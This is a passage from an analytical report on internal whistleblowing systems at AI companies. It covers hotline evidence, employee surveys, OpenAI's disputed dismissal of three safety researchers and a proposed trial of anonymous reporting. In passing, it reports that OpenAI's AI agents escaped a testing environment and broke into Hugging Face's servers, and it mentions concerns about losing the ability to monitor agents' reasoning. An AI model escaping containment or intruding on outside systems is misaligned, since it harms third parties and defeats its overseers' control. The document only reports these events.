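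| Change associated with heavier use (one standard deviation) | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

With heavier use of its internal reporting system, a company that would otherwise face 50 lawsuits would have about two fewer in the following year. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that heavier internal use was associated with more reports to regulators. Heavier use was also associated with fewer government fines, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019).

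Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. If reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, those companies should have faced more lawsuits.

The link between more reports and fewer lawsuits is much weaker evidence that getting more reports prevents lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and in the smaller group with governance data, companies with weak governance were less likely to use their systems actively. Suppose well-run companies receive two reports per 100 employees and face four lawsuits a year, while badly run ones receive one report and face six. Companies with twice as many reports would then have a third fewer lawsuits, even if no report prevented one. Managers who manipulate the accounts may also discourage reporting, which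 would produce the same pattern.

A stronger study would need reporting to increase at some companies for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. For example, a hotline provider could roll out a better web form to its customers in random order, then compare how often early and late recipients were sued. Even those results would apply only partly to AI safety, because a dangerous model may harm people outside the company long before anyone sues.

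Stubben and Welch favor the explanation that reports give managers a chance to fix problems early. This explanation depends on managers acting, so it fits the view that follow-up matters most. But managers cannot act on a report if the employee gave up halfway through the form.

### What AI employees know and fear

The best information on AI employees' attitudes still comes from AIWI's interviews, which found that some employees knew little about their companies' reporting systems and some distrusted them. A company can fix the lack of knowledge with a clear notice, but that may not reduce the distrust. The two problems can also reinforce each other, as with the insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. The individual remarks AIWI has published illustrate how this happens, but not how many employees feel the same way.

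A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could help answer this question. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what they know about raising concerns, what stops them from doing so, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

Employees choose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about reporting may be more likely to do so, so the results may not represent all employees. Participants can skip any question, including which company they work for, so AIWI may be unable to tell whether distrust is concentrated at one company. AIWI tries to keep out impostors by asking small questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

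The survey also shows how hard it is to promise anonymity convincingly. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says further down the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but an anxious employee who reads both statements could still decide not to take the survey.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity. Movchan is a marketing agency, and its question combined safety with capability and accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who kept quiet about a sales claim they doubted. The figure is also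 about meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, and the same people might have used an anonymous form.

Many AI employees speak openly about danger in general. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. In a post quoted by Zvi, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), in September staff at several companies were discussing the risks in office chats and at private dinners, and some were urging top executives to pause.

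Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a specific failure that only four people could know about. The signer doesn't reveal a confidential test result or accuse a manager. An employee can therefore speak openly about AI risk and still be afraid to report the missing pathogen test.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Soon afterwards, around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The reasons are disputed, and this is the most closely watched recent case of an AI company dismissing staff who had raised safety concerns.

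In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for that investigation, and its report came out in late August.

The table gives the researchers' own accounts, as described in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, reported by the American broadcaster NPR) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

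| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had once needed access for work, and could not get IT to remove it afterwards |

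Korbak said that OpenAI told him this only verbally and gave no details of what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in their public letter. It told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside safety assessors inside the company.

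Nobody outside OpenAI can check either account against the evidence. OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rules they broke, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but would also be convenient if its case were weak. OpenAI could also have been right about one of the three researchers and wrong about another, since their cases differ. Wang's case concerns an inbox rather than METR, and her explanation leaves open whether she opened the inbox after she stopped needing it.

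Dismissals like these are hard to judge from outside even when the company gives a reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

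### Talking to evaluators outside set procedures

The dispute with Korbak and Balesni is about everyday communication with outside safety organisations, and none of the three researchers has described filing a report through a hotline. In its first statement, which Zvi reproduces, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures". In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits.

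In this case the employees were asking the company to be more formal. A written rule could have told Korbak which records he could show METR, what he could explain in conversation, and whom to ask when he was unsure. It would also have let him prove that he had followed it, or let OpenAI say how he had broken it. Written reasons for a dismissal would help in the same way. Neither would make it harder for an employee to raise a concern.

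OpenAI has good reasons to limit what staff tell outsiders, since an evaluator investigating a hack may see security weaknesses and training methods. But requiring lawyers to review every answer could defeat the purpose of the evaluation. METR's direct questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it trained its models, and a slow approval process might have prevented that correction.

Informal contact also carries legal risk. California's SB 53 probably would not protect an employee who told METR about a danger, though it might protect one who gave the same warning to a manager.

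A formal report can also help the person who makes it. OpenAI recommends raising safety concerns first in ordinary discussions, which may leave no record. If Korbak had also sent his warnings through the Integrity Line under his own name, he would have had dated proof for any later lawsuit that OpenAI knew of them before it dismissed him, though not of why it did so. The engineer could get much the same benefit from a short email to Compliance after a conversation about the missing test.

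### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The researchers knew these colleagues well, but they were also in a dispute with OpenAI, and they did not say how many people had told them this.

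Zvi, who largely sides with the researchers, noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly. Fear could explain their silence, but so could legal advice or respect for colleagues' privacy. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their letter shows political concern about retaliation, but it does not show that reporting fell.

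The dismissals may plausibly have discouraged people, but nobody has measured it. OpenAI could compare how many named and anonymous safety concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted outside evaluators, in the months before and after October. A fall in both kinds of report would suggest that people had given up on the company's channels, or that there was less to report. If named reports fell and anonymous ones rose, people were probably afraid but still trusted the Integrity Line to conceal their identities.

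### Why form and trust are hard to separate

That second possibility is a problem for the claim that form hardly matters, because anonymity is part of a report's form and also protects against retaliation. A company that stops asking for names changes what employees expect to happen to them after they report.

As an invented example, suppose an employee values getting a problem fixed at 100 points, would lose 400 points if the company retaliated, and loses 5 points to the effort of reporting. A named report always identifies her, and an anonymous one has a 25% chance of doing so. The company can retaliate only if it knows who she is. She reports if her expected gain is above zero.

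| | Company acts on half of reports | Company acts on one report in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Named report, 20% risk of retaliation | −35 | −75 |
| Anonymous report, 20% risk of retaliation if identified | +25 | −15 |
| Named report, 5% risk of retaliation | +25 | −15 |

The first figure is the 50 points she gains on average from a possible repair, minus 80 for possible retaliation and 5 for effort. Hiding her name helps her as much as cutting the risk of retaliation from 20% to 5%. But if the company rarely acts, she stays silent in every case. A form that took no effort would add only 5 points, too few to change any of her decisions.

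On these numbers, the sceptics are right that shortening a form achieves little when people are afraid, but wrong to assume the same about removing names. The Bangladesh experiment supports this distinction, because more workers disclosed harassment when the survey protected their answers, even though the factory did not change how it treated complaints. The expectation that nobody will act may matter more to someone deciding whether to file a report than it did to workers answering a caller's question.

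Whether a company can follow up also depends on the form of the report. It cannot send feedback to someone who posts an unsigned letter with no return address. Soltes found four companies whose telephone hotline was an answering machine or answering service, so they could not question callers who withheld their names.

Comparing existing companies will not separate the effect of a report's form from the effect of what happens after it, because good and bad practices tend to occur together. In Soltes' sample, 13% of companies discouraged people from reporting anonymously, and companies with a larger number of recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so. He estimated that a company with one violation had a 10% chance of discouraging anonymous reports, and a company with three had a 17% chance. If employees at such companies report less, the discouraging wording could be the cause,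 or they could have learned from experience not to trust their managers.

An experiment could separate the effect of a report's form from the effect of what happens after it by randomly assigning departments to four groups. All four would have the same written protection against retaliation and the same investigators.

| | No deadline for a reply | Reply guaranteed within seven days |
|---|---|---|
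| Existing confidential form | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Two-way anonymous form | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Group 3 would show the effect of changing the form while protection and response times stay fixed, and group 2 would show the effect of faster replies with the same form. If people need both safety and an answer, only group 4 would report much more. The researchers would also have to count confirmed problems, since a new form might bring in more reports without revealing any new problems. Before the trial, they could ask staff in every department how much they fear retaliation. If anonymity works by reducing fear, it should help most in the departments where staff are most afraid.

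One AI company would be too small for this trial. At NAVEX's median rate, a company of 2,000 people would receive about eight reports per group in a year, and chance alone could easily double or halve that number. Even a simple comparison of two forms would need about 24,000 employees for a year to detect a 30% increase reliably. Several AI companies would have to take part for more than a year, or a hotline provider could run the trial among its customers in other industries.

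Without a trial, comparing reports before and after a company changes its policy may not isolate the policy's effect. OpenAI's January 2026 revision seems promising for such a comparison because it set deadlines for misconduct reports while the Integrity Line stayed open. But SB 53 changed employees' legal protection that same month, and the dismissals in October may have changed what employees feared. Even if OpenAI published its monthly figures, they could not separate the effects of these changes.
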